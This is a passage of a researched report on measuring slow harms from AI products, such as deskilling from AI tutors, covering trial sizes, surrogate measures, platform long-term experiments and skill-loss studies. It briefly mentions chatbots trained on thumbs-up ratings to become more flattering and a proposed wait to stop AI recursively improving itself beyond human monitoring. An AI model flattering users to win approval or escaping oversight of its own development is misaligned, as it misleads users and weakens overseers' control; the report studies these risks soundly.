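People in the comparison group don't have the company's tutor, but they can use a rival's. Suppose any AI tutor lowers the share of students who pass an unassisted test from 28.4% to 22.4%, the same fall as in the colonoscopy study. If 40% of the comparison group adopts a rival product, its pass rate falls to 26%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, and the trial needs about 2,200 people per group instead of 820. If 80% adopts a rival, the difference is 1.2 points and the trial needs about 19,300 people per group.

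A large company can recruit the extra people, but the trial now measures how much worse off students are with this tutor than with whatever they would otherwise have used. That may be the right comparison for one company's release decision. It is a bad guide to the total harm, because ten companies could each run an honest trial, find almost no difference, and together cause the full six-point fall.

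If researchers know who used which tutor, they can partly correct for this. Dividing the 3.6-point difference by the 60% of the comparison group who did not use AI recovers the original 6 points. The correction works only if the rival tutors are equally harmful and people report their use accurately. It also magnifies chance errors, fivefold if 80% of the comparison group adopts a rival.

### Effects that need wide adoption

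Some effects don't exist when only 1% of people have a system. Teachers will keep setting the same homework and exams if one student in a hundred uses an AI tutor, but they may stop setting essays if nearly every student does. That change would also affect the students who never used the tutor.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans argues that tests before release can find the direct effects of AI but not its "equilibrium" effects, which emerge once people have adjusted to one another's use of it. He gives the example of AI that makes students harder to assess and so less motivated, but later also gives them new ways to learn. A short test might find only the bad effect and delay a useful product. He also mentions a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes behaviour more broadly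 after its release.

A company can sometimes study such effects by releasing a product to whole communities, for example by giving the tutor to every student in some schools and to nobody in others. This takes many more people, because students at the same school resemble one another and each extra student adds less information. If schools have 500 students each, and differences between schools account for 5% of the variation in results, the trial needs about 26 times as many students. Instead of 820 students per group, it would need about 21,300, or 43 schools per group.

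That is still possible for a large company. But measuring an effect on a national job market or an election would require randomly assigning whole countries, and there aren't enough countries. For these effects, sample size is again the tighter limit, however many users the company has.

### The case for learning by release

If some harms appear only after wide adoption, waiting may delay their discovery. Gans models this with a planner, such as a government, that chooses what share of possible AI use to allow in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b.

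The crucial assumption is that, if AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of use it allowed in the first. The planner learns nothing with no adoption and is certain to learn the truth with full adoption. If partial adoption reveals no harm, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 3, and the planner thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is harmful and values the second period 0.9 times as much as the first. Full adoption has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period, so a planner who could never learn anything would refuse. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner can then stop it if it is harmful, for a second-period payoff of 0, or continue if it is safe, for a payoff of 1. Since the chance that AI is safe is 60%, this adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, for a total of 0.34.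 Releasing AI to everyone is therefore better than refusing it, even though the planner expects a loss in the first period.

This calculation depends on the planner being able to reduce use later. Gans also considers irreversible adoption, where use in the second period can't fall below its level in the first. Bad news is then less valuable, because the planner can only hold back people who haven't started. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period for three beliefs about the risk, with the same b and d.

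| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(These figures come from maximizing Gans's payoff function directly, because two of the solutions printed in his January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips.)

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a mildly pessimistic planner becomes bolder because a partial release might bring enough reassurance to justify going further. Gans contrasts this with earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who assume that knowledge about harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses AI. Under that assumption, faster adoption doesn't speed up learning, and irreversibility is a reason to wait.

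The model overstates how quickly use produces knowledge about delayed harm. If the harm takes longer than the first period to appear, even full adoption won't reveal it in time, and the planner should behave as it would with no learning. Committed harm is also a kind of irreversibility, even when people can quit the product at any time.

The model also assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption. The sample-size figures suggest this is wrong for harms such as skill loss, because a careful study of 10,000 users can detect a six-point fall almost as reliably as a study of a million. If 1% adoption were enough to show whether AI causes the harm, the planner who saw a 40% chance of harm would get a payoff of about 0.54 from a small trial, compared with 0.34 from releasing AI to everyone.

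Gans's argument for speed is therefore most convincing for effects that appear only when a product is widely adopted. But releasing the product to whole schools or towns may be enough to find even those effects.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu propose disclosure rather than a fixed waiting period. Developers would state what their safety evidence covers, including who took part, how they used the product and how long the researchers followed them. They would also report the exact configuration they tested, because memory settings and standing instructions can change how the same model behaves from one session to the next.

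Under this proposal, a company with two months of data could say that it had found no loss of unassisted performance among adults over that period, but couldn't claim that years of daily use were safe. Simulated users could help show how a chatbot behaves over many conversations, but claims about its effects on people would need evidence from people.

They also use this to answer the objection about cost and delay. They ask for less evidence about tools with narrow uses, and they don't require a company to rule out every long-term harm before release. Companies could test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence accumulates. For example, the tutoring company could make some students attempt each problem before seeing a hint, and compare them with the others while a longer study continues.

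The proposal fits the time constraint because a company can release a product before the longest study ends, as long as it is honest about what it doesn't know. The proposal is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the company doesn't control how people use it and so can't easily keep its claim narrow. One person may use the chatbot to draft an occasional email, while another may confide in it every day.

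An honest statement also doesn't limit exposure. A company could truthfully say that it has no evidence beyond two months, release the product to everyone, and cause just as much harm as before. The proposal would protect people better if it were combined with a cap on exposure that rises as the follow-up gets longer.

### The 60 to 90 day wait

A mandatory wait for new AI models is already under discussion, but for a purpose other than catching delayed harms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation with "speed limits" to stop AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The fear is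 that each model will speed up work on the next until people can no longer monitor or control the process.

Amodei's 90-day wait restricts what a developer does with a model in its own research. It isn't meant for observing members of the public who use the model, and it would be a poor way to detect slow harm to them. Even if a company used the 90 days for a trial, a month of analysis would leave only two months of exposure, which is too short for a harm that takes six months to appear.

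The wait might still help researchers indirectly by lengthening the gaps between models, though perhaps not by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model of AI progress to test the policy. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by only about four months in total, because developers would continue their research with the previous model.

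Amodei's plan also gives some idea of how long a company in a competitive market is willing to wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which The Straits Times attributes partly to pressure from investors, although Amodei says the period may grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate even for the risk it is meant to address. A seven-month rollout gate would last about 15 times as long and would hold back a product that customers are waiting to buy.

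## Long experiments on online platforms and early prediction of their results

A company wouldn't need a seven-month gate if a measurement from the first two weeks could predict the late result. Online platforms have worked on making such predictions for years, because they care whether people will still use the product next year but want to decide on each change this month. They have learned a good deal about when early and late effects agree, though nearly all of it concerns usage and revenue.

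### How often short tests get the direction right

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarize a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later, given seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. They note that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its standing instructions.

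Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and a 2019 paper covering 13 organizations reported that most lasted two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign, so if a change increases use in the first week, it usually still increases use later. They also thought that published accounts exaggerate the problem, because reversals make more interesting stories. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction.

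Netflix provides the most detailed evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 versions of the company's personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average effect over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction and the full result would have led to the same launch decision. The launch decisions matched about 95% of the time, and the prediction never favoured a version that the full result showed to be significantly worse.

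This is good evidence that two weeks of data can often stand in for two months. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, though, because most versions made no significant difference. For every 100 versions that deserved a launch on the full result, a team following the prediction would have launched 65, along with about 17 that the full result didn't support. Together with the 95%, these figures imply that only about one version in ten deserved a launch, so a team that never launched anything would have agreed with the full results about 90% of the time. They also imply that the prediction supported launching only about 90 versions, and finding no harmful ones among 90 is compatible with a true rate of harmful versions of up to about 3%.

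Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed launches are worth accepting. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to find the same gains, but the shorter tests would leave room for up to four times as many. This makes sense for missed improvements, because a company can make up for them by testing more ideas, but it can't make up for a missed harm that way.

A 63-day test is also short. The AI tutor's harm took 26 weeks to appear, so such a test would have ended four months too early. And because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, the prediction partly covers days already measured. Suppose a change raises use by 1% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2% for the next seven. The average over all 63 days is about +0.07%, so the early and late results would both be positive even though the effect reversed on day 15.

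### Effects that keep growing

An effect can change greatly in size without changing direction. According to Sigerson and colleagues, badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first in a test, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. A ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users.

If an effect closes half of the remaining gap to its final size in each half-life of H days, the share visible after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/H). The table compares the one-month half-life from the workshop with two longer ones.

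| Length of test | Half-life of 1 month | Half-life of 3 months | Half-life of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| 2 weeks | 28% | 10% | 5% |
| 9 weeks | 77% | 38% | 22% |
| 6 months | 98% | 75% | 50% |

Small effects need much larger trials to detect, so a harm with a three-month half-life could be obvious in the long run but look like zero after two weeks. This would not count as a reversal, so the finding that reversals are rare does not show that such harms are rare.

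Pandora, an American music-streaming service, ran an experiment long enough to see an effect grow to its full size. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company varied the number of ads for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads in each break. Another 10% of listeners kept the usual schedule. Almost 35 million people took part, and everyone stayed in the same group throughout. Pandora couldn't find an advertiser for every slot, so the lightest group heard about 2.7 ads an hour and the heaviest about 5.

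By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A test lasting a month or two could have found an effect only a third as large.

That difference could easily change a decision. Suppose Pandora had been willing to add one ad per hour as long as it reduced listening by less than 1%. A month-long test would have estimated the loss at roughly 0.7%, and the company would have added the ad. That would have been the wrong decision, because the test would have correctly found that the ad reduced listening but underestimated by how much.

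Goli and colleagues suggest that people take time to notice a change in the number of ads, and that listening is a habit that weakens gradually. About 18% of the lost listening came from fewer hours on the days people listened. The rest came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped using Pandora.

Effects on different outcomes can also stabilize at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports on another Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million users over 18 months. Again, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. If the company had ended the test once the effect on subscriptions stabilized, it would have underestimated the loss of listening.

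Goli and colleagues also checked whether Pandora could have skipped the experiment. Some people already hear more ads than others because advertisers pay more to reach certain cities and age groups, so researchers could compare those who hear more with those who hear fewer. These comparisons often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. For example, they suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

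### Reversals at Facebook, YouTube and Bing

The results of a few long experiments did reverse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which Facebook weakened the quality controls in its ranking algorithm for a random group of users. Switching off the controls on clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest effect. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

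YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and saw the opposite pattern. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

Facebook also tried sending some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. The company's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), say they ran the experiment for a year because they suspected that happier users would eventually use the site more. Use fell at first but slowly recovered, and after a year the people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more. A two-week test would have led the company to keep sending the extra notifications.

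Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. As Sigerson and colleagues recount, people at first worked harder to refine their searches, which would show up as extra activity in a simple count of searches. But they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

In each of these cases, people responded immediately to something that they later grew tired of or stopped trusting. Readers click on a misleading headline right away, but their disappointment builds up over months. The experts at the workshop said that reversals are more common when a change affects content quality. They also gave the examples of games that push players too hard to spend money and some pricing tests in which the timing of bookings distorts the early results. An AI company that makes its chatbot more flattering is changing the quality of its answers, so it should worry about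 reversals more than a company that changes the colour of a button.

It is hard to say how rare reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence, mainly because long experiments are expensive. Companies reserve them for their most important changes, and teams usually stop a test early if it shows a very large effect, good or bad. Changes that are obviously harmful in the first week therefore almost never get a long follow-up. We know more about how apparently good changes turn out, which is useful for release decisions, but the companies chose which of those changes to follow.

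### Holdout groups and what they cost

Most companies don't want to delay a promising feature for a year, so some release it to everyone except a holdout group. Because the group is chosen at random, a difference between it and other users that appears a year later is probably due to the feature. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks, then use a holdout group to judge a team's work over six to twelve months.

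A team can also use a holdout group to measure the combined effect of many changes. Suppose the team launches 20 features in a year, and short tests suggest that each increases use by 0.5%. If comparison with the holdout group shows a total gain of 4% instead of the expected 10%, the short tests overestimated the gain. But the team can't tell from this which features failed, or whether some did harm.

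Holdout groups are expensive, partly because engineers have to keep an old version of the product working for a few people. Those people also miss out if the new version is better. Facebook has a group of roughly 14.5 million people who never see ads in their News Feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media. Or do they?* If ads would otherwise have brought in $20 a year from each of them, the group would cost the company $290 million a year.

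That group also made possible one of the few long experiments that measured something other than use or revenue. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) measured how much people valued Facebook by offering them money to give it up. After nine years of the company's experiment, they compared 53,083 people with and without ads and found no significant difference, with both groups valuing Facebook at about $31 to $32. So people can be exposed for years to something they say they dislike without valuing the product less. This is mildly reassuring about long exposure in general. It would be less reassuring about an AI companion, because someone dependent on it would also demand more money to give it up.

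A more basic weakness of holdout groups is that they detect delayed harm without limiting it. Suppose the tutoring company gives its product to everyone except a 5% holdout group. The harm appears in week 26, and the difference between the groups is very clear. But 950,000 people have already used the tutor, and 19,000 of them will come to harm.

If the company instead gave the tutor to 1% of people, the comparison would be almost as informative and only 200 people would be harmed. But a holdout group lets the company sell the tutor to 95% of customers while the experiment runs.

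### Predicting the late outcome

A surrogate measure is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. For example, cancer researchers may use the size of a tumour to predict survival. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as usage in the first week to predict usage after six months. The experts at the workshop said that this is often hard to improve on with more elaborate methods.

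Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one prediction. The surrogate index is the late outcome we would expect for a person, given their early measurements:

Index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what we knew about the person beforehand. Researchers estimate the index from older data that include both the early measurements and the late outcome. They then run a short experiment, use the index to predict each participant's late outcome, and compare the two groups' average predictions.

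Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, which researchers had followed for nine years. They set aside the later results from Riverside and used data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment. Six quarters of data from Riverside were enough to produce an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect. The estimate's standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was 35% smaller than with the full nine years of results, because the predictions leave out much of the luck that affects people's later careers.

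Predicting nine years from 18 months is impressive, and shows that the idea can work for outcomes that matter more than clicks. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the method on nine long trials in development economics and found that its estimates were too low on average. We would expect this if the early measurements missed some of the ways a programme helped people. A prediction could understate a harm for the same reason.

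The method assumes that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, an assumption statisticians call surrogacy. Under this assumption, two people with the same early measurements and background have the same expected late outcome, even if only one of them received the treatment. The method also assumes comparability, meaning that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the older data and the new experiment.

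### When the prediction has the wrong sign

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know how a new version will affect its users' well-being after a year, measured on a ten-point scale. In the past, changes that raised users' first-month ratings of the chatbot by one point also raised their later well-being by 0.5 points. The new version is warmer and raises ratings by one point, so the company predicts that it will raise well-being by 0.5 points.

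But the warmer chatbot also leads people to see their friends less, which lowers their well-being by 0.8 points without affecting their ratings. The true effect on well-being is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 points. A larger experiment would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer, because the ratings did go up and do predict well-being.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, used the name "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for people, yet the treatment as a whole harms them. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a medical example. Regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

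The company could reduce the error by measuring more things. If it had asked people in the first month how often they saw their friends, the index could have included some of the missing 0.8 points. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason. However, the company would have to think of asking about friends, and the change would have to begin before the survey. If people begin to withdraw from their friends only in the fourth month, a first-month survey can't predict it unless something such as very heavy use reliably comes first. Surrogates are therefore least dependable for the harms with the longest onset delays, which companies would most like to predict.

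*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging this risk. The first is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the warm chatbot does. The second is whether something else explains the link between the surrogate and the outcome. For example, cheerful people might both rate chatbots highly and report greater well-being a year later, in which case raising their ratings would not improve their well-being. The third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in one group while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another. Reminders, for instance, might increase practice mainly among students who already practise enough, when only the others would benefit from practising more.

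A company that can answer "probably not" to all three questions has some reason to trust its surrogate. It would be hard to give that answer with much confidence for a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to marriage advice.

Continued exposure also makes early prediction harder. The later effects of job training come from what people gained before it ended, but people who use a chatbot usually keep using it, so it continues to affect them after the early measurements. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier work on surrogates dealt with the long-term effects of short-term treatments, and it develops a method for treatments that continue.

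Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, examined 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, and found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. They suggest an alternative that requires neither assumption in its usual form. They predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days by finding past experiments whose effects started out similarly and using how those turned out. This is sensible if a company has many completed long experiments. Predicting a loss of skill after six months this way would require many past experiments that lasted at least that long and tested people without the AI.

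### Why optimizing a surrogate can break it

A surrogate that predicts well can stop doing so once a team tries to raise it. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that engagement after seven days correlates with engagement after 60 days. A team under pressure to raise the seven-day figure could send users a notification every seven days.

Suppose past changes improved the product, and because people liked it more, 10% more of them returned on day 7 and 5% more on day 60. The notification also brings 10% more people back on day 7, so the model predicts a 5% gain on day 60. But the extra people opened the app because their phones buzzed. If they like the product no more than before, the later gain could be zero, or negative if the notifications annoy them.

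This is Goodhart's law again, with the surrogate as the target. Athey and colleagues give the example of ad clicks, which may predict purchases when the ads are informative but not when they are clickbait.

Choosing the best-looking changes from many tests makes this worse, even if nobody is trying to game the measure. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes. Ten of them resemble the notification, with a predicted gain of 0.5% and a true effect below zero. The other 990 are ordinary improvements with predicted gains of less than 0.4%. If the company launches the ten changes with the highest predictions, it launches all ten harmful ones, even though they make up only 1% of the changes tested.

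Real cases are presumably much less extreme. Netflix's results suggest that this doesn't happen often, at least for recommendation algorithms over two months, since none of the versions that the prediction favoured was significantly harmful. But an AI company may optimize much harder than a team choosing among finished features. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training of GPT-4o, training adjusted the model toward answers that earned a thumbs-up. A surrogate that was reliable for comparing earlier chatbots might fail for one trained to score well on it.

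The practical remedy is to keep checking the surrogate against long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few are very valuable, and that a surrogate learned from one kind of test may mislead when a company applies it to another. Older results also go out of date as products change, and chatbots change quickly.

### From engagement to skill and belief

Platform experiments measured use and revenue because companies record these automatically for every user. Harm to skill, belief or welfare may have no clear relation to either. A student who can no longer solve problems alone might use an AI tutor more, and the company could correctly predict this increase six months ahead without learning anything about the harm. The high agreement between early and late results at Netflix is evidence about the accuracy of its forecasts, but not about whether it was forecasting the right outcome.

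Platforms have sometimes measured other outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can affect how often people say they have experienced harassment and similar problems. But the effects on satisfaction, well-being and political polarization are seldom large enough for a typical experiment to detect. These effects may be small, or the tests may be too short to detect them. Chatbots could have larger effects, because talking to someone every day is a stronger intervention than reordering a list of posts.

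The evidence on timing is more useful for AI, at least as a warning. Pandora's listeners were responding to something simple that they could hear, yet their behaviour took more than a year to settle. Some gradual changes in people's skills or beliefs may take at least as long.

The experiments also suggest a way to test for such changes, because an early measurement of an outcome is usually a good guide to its later direction. A company worried about deskilling should therefore measure unassisted performance from the first month, rather than rely on substitutes such as homework scores, which can improve because the AI does the homework. If it tested the same randomly chosen groups after one, three and six months, it could see a small loss growing before the full effect appeared. This wouldn't give early warning of a harm that begins only in month six, but it could reveal a gradual one several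 months sooner.

Pandora's trial shows that a company can keep groups, each containing 1% of its users, on different treatments for nearly two years. Testing people's skills or beliefs costs more than logging their listening hours, but a large AI company could afford to test a few thousand people instead of tracking 35 million.

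## Controlled experiments on skill after AI is taken away

The standard way to measure unassisted performance is to give a random half of a group AI help while they practise a task, let the others practise without it, and then test everyone without AI. This can reveal within an hour a lack of skill that a company might otherwise miss for months. Similarly, a student with a chatbot may hand in good homework all year and show a lack of skill only in the final exam. If a test on the first day would already have shown it, the onset delay was short, and most of the wait was detection delay.

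### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports one of the largest of these trials, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

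KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test. A company that looked only at practice scores would have ranked GPT Base well above the control group's textbook, even though students learned the least with GPT Base.

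Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch". The 17% loss is about 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average student to roughly the 42nd percentile. The hints seem to have removed most of the harm, although Fan (2026) cautions in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that failing to detect a deficit doesn't establish that there was none. Students given hints did no visibly better on the test, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems.

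### Losses after a few minutes of use

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people solved fewer problems on their own and gave up more often after AI-assisted sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

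Part of that gap is probably spurious. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In all, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group.

A second experiment screened its 667 participants with a short test before the AI became available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. A third experiment tested 201 people on reading comprehension. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group, and again skipped more.

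Adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so something other than forgetting must explain the loss. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems and was better practised. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Participants were paid the same however well they did, so giving up didn't reduce their earnings, and they might have tried harder in a real exam.

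Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied 124 adults solving logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone before and after a 20-minute middle phase. For that phase, the researchers randomly gave people no AI, AI they could use by giving up a small number of points, or AI that required giving up more points. Each request revealed the correct position of one object.

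All three groups improved in the number of objects they placed correctly per minute, by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. This is the order we would expect if AI slows learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap AI and no AI passed only a lenient test, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Accuracy was the same in all three groups, so any loss was in speed.

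In the same paper, people who asked for help later placed 3.42 objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who never asked. This comparison is less trustworthy because 33 of the 75 people who never asked could have, and they may have been better at puzzles or keener to solve them alone.

Another result is more useful to a company reading its own logs. Wu and colleagues used people's scores in the middle phase to predict their final scores. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI, because their scores with it made them look more skilled than they were, and too low for people who hadn't used it.

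### Programmers learning a new library

In a trial run through an Anthropic research programme and reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. On a 27-point quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower than the control group, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The control group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how that group learned more.

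The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working.

Several programmers criticized the study. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the control group had worse tools and more time pressure, since the test site apparently lacked ordinary aids such as code completion. This is a good reason to distrust the speed comparison. The effect on the quiz results is less clear, because the group with the worse tools scored higher. Typing everything unaided may have taught them more than normal work would have, in which case the study overstates the loss.

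sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* objects that the quiz measured near-immediate recall, and asks what a test a day or a week later would have found. The trial can't answer that.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that they may do more tasks. If a programmer learns 75% as much from each task, completing a third more tasks makes up the difference. The trial gave both groups the same two tasks, so it couldn't detect this. Goedecke also notes that about half of the AI group retyped the generated code by hand, which hid a time saving of around 25% among the rest.

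### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right and the AI group scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, the control group got 50.0% and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays without AI at the one-week follow-up.

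The later gain is uncertain. It narrowly misses statistical significance, and Contractor and Reyes had put it at 5.1 points in a July version of the paper. Cheating may explain up to about a fifth of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, though nobody broke them a week later.

The result may differ partly because these students had a fixed amount of time and no single answer to copy. They most often asked the AI to explain things, and they spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they used it mainly to get answers.

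Contractor and Reyes classified 9% of the undergraduates who used AI, roughly seven students, as having handed the work over to it. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but rated the essays they wrote unaided a week later slightly below the control group's. Seven students are too few to establish much, but a company that saw only the first essays would have thought these students were the most successful users.

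Other trials also give reasons not to assume harm. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. They also cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a decision-making task in which Karny and colleagues found that AI helped while it was available. They detected neither a loss nor a gain afterwards.

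Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average of 0.19 is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary chatbots. But it is strong evidence that AI help does not always weaken people's skills.

Most of the evidence that asking AI for explanations is safe and asking it for answers is harmful compares people who chose how to use it, and those people may have differed to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' data, people who had access to the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group. Neither group used AI, so the difference probably reflects the kind of people who turn it down.

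Experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six that gave everyone the same AI but pushed some people to do more of the thinking themselves, for example by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. Later test scores rose in four of the six. In one of the other two, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their exam results.

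### Testing people without AI at the gate

These results suggest that a company could test for some kinds of deskilling within days. With the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate as before, it would need about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Size of loss | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (programmers) | 29 |
| 0.42 (reading comprehension) | 89 |
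| 0.20 (fractions, second experiment) | 393 |
| 0.19 (Turkish students with GPT Base) | 435 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

In an experiment with about 1,300 students, the tutoring company could compare a version that gives answers, a version that gives hints, and no tutor. If the version that gives answers did worst, the company could release the one that gives hints. The experiment would cost far less than holding a rollout gate for seven months, and the company could repeat it for every new model.

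These experiments are reliable only if people who aren't supposed to use AI don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then 25% of those people used it anyway, even after stricter warnings. This hides part of the effect, as it does when students use a rival tutor, and if 30% of them do it, the trial needs about twice as many people. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching to a platform that recorded people's screens, and Contractor and Reyes had supervisors in the room.

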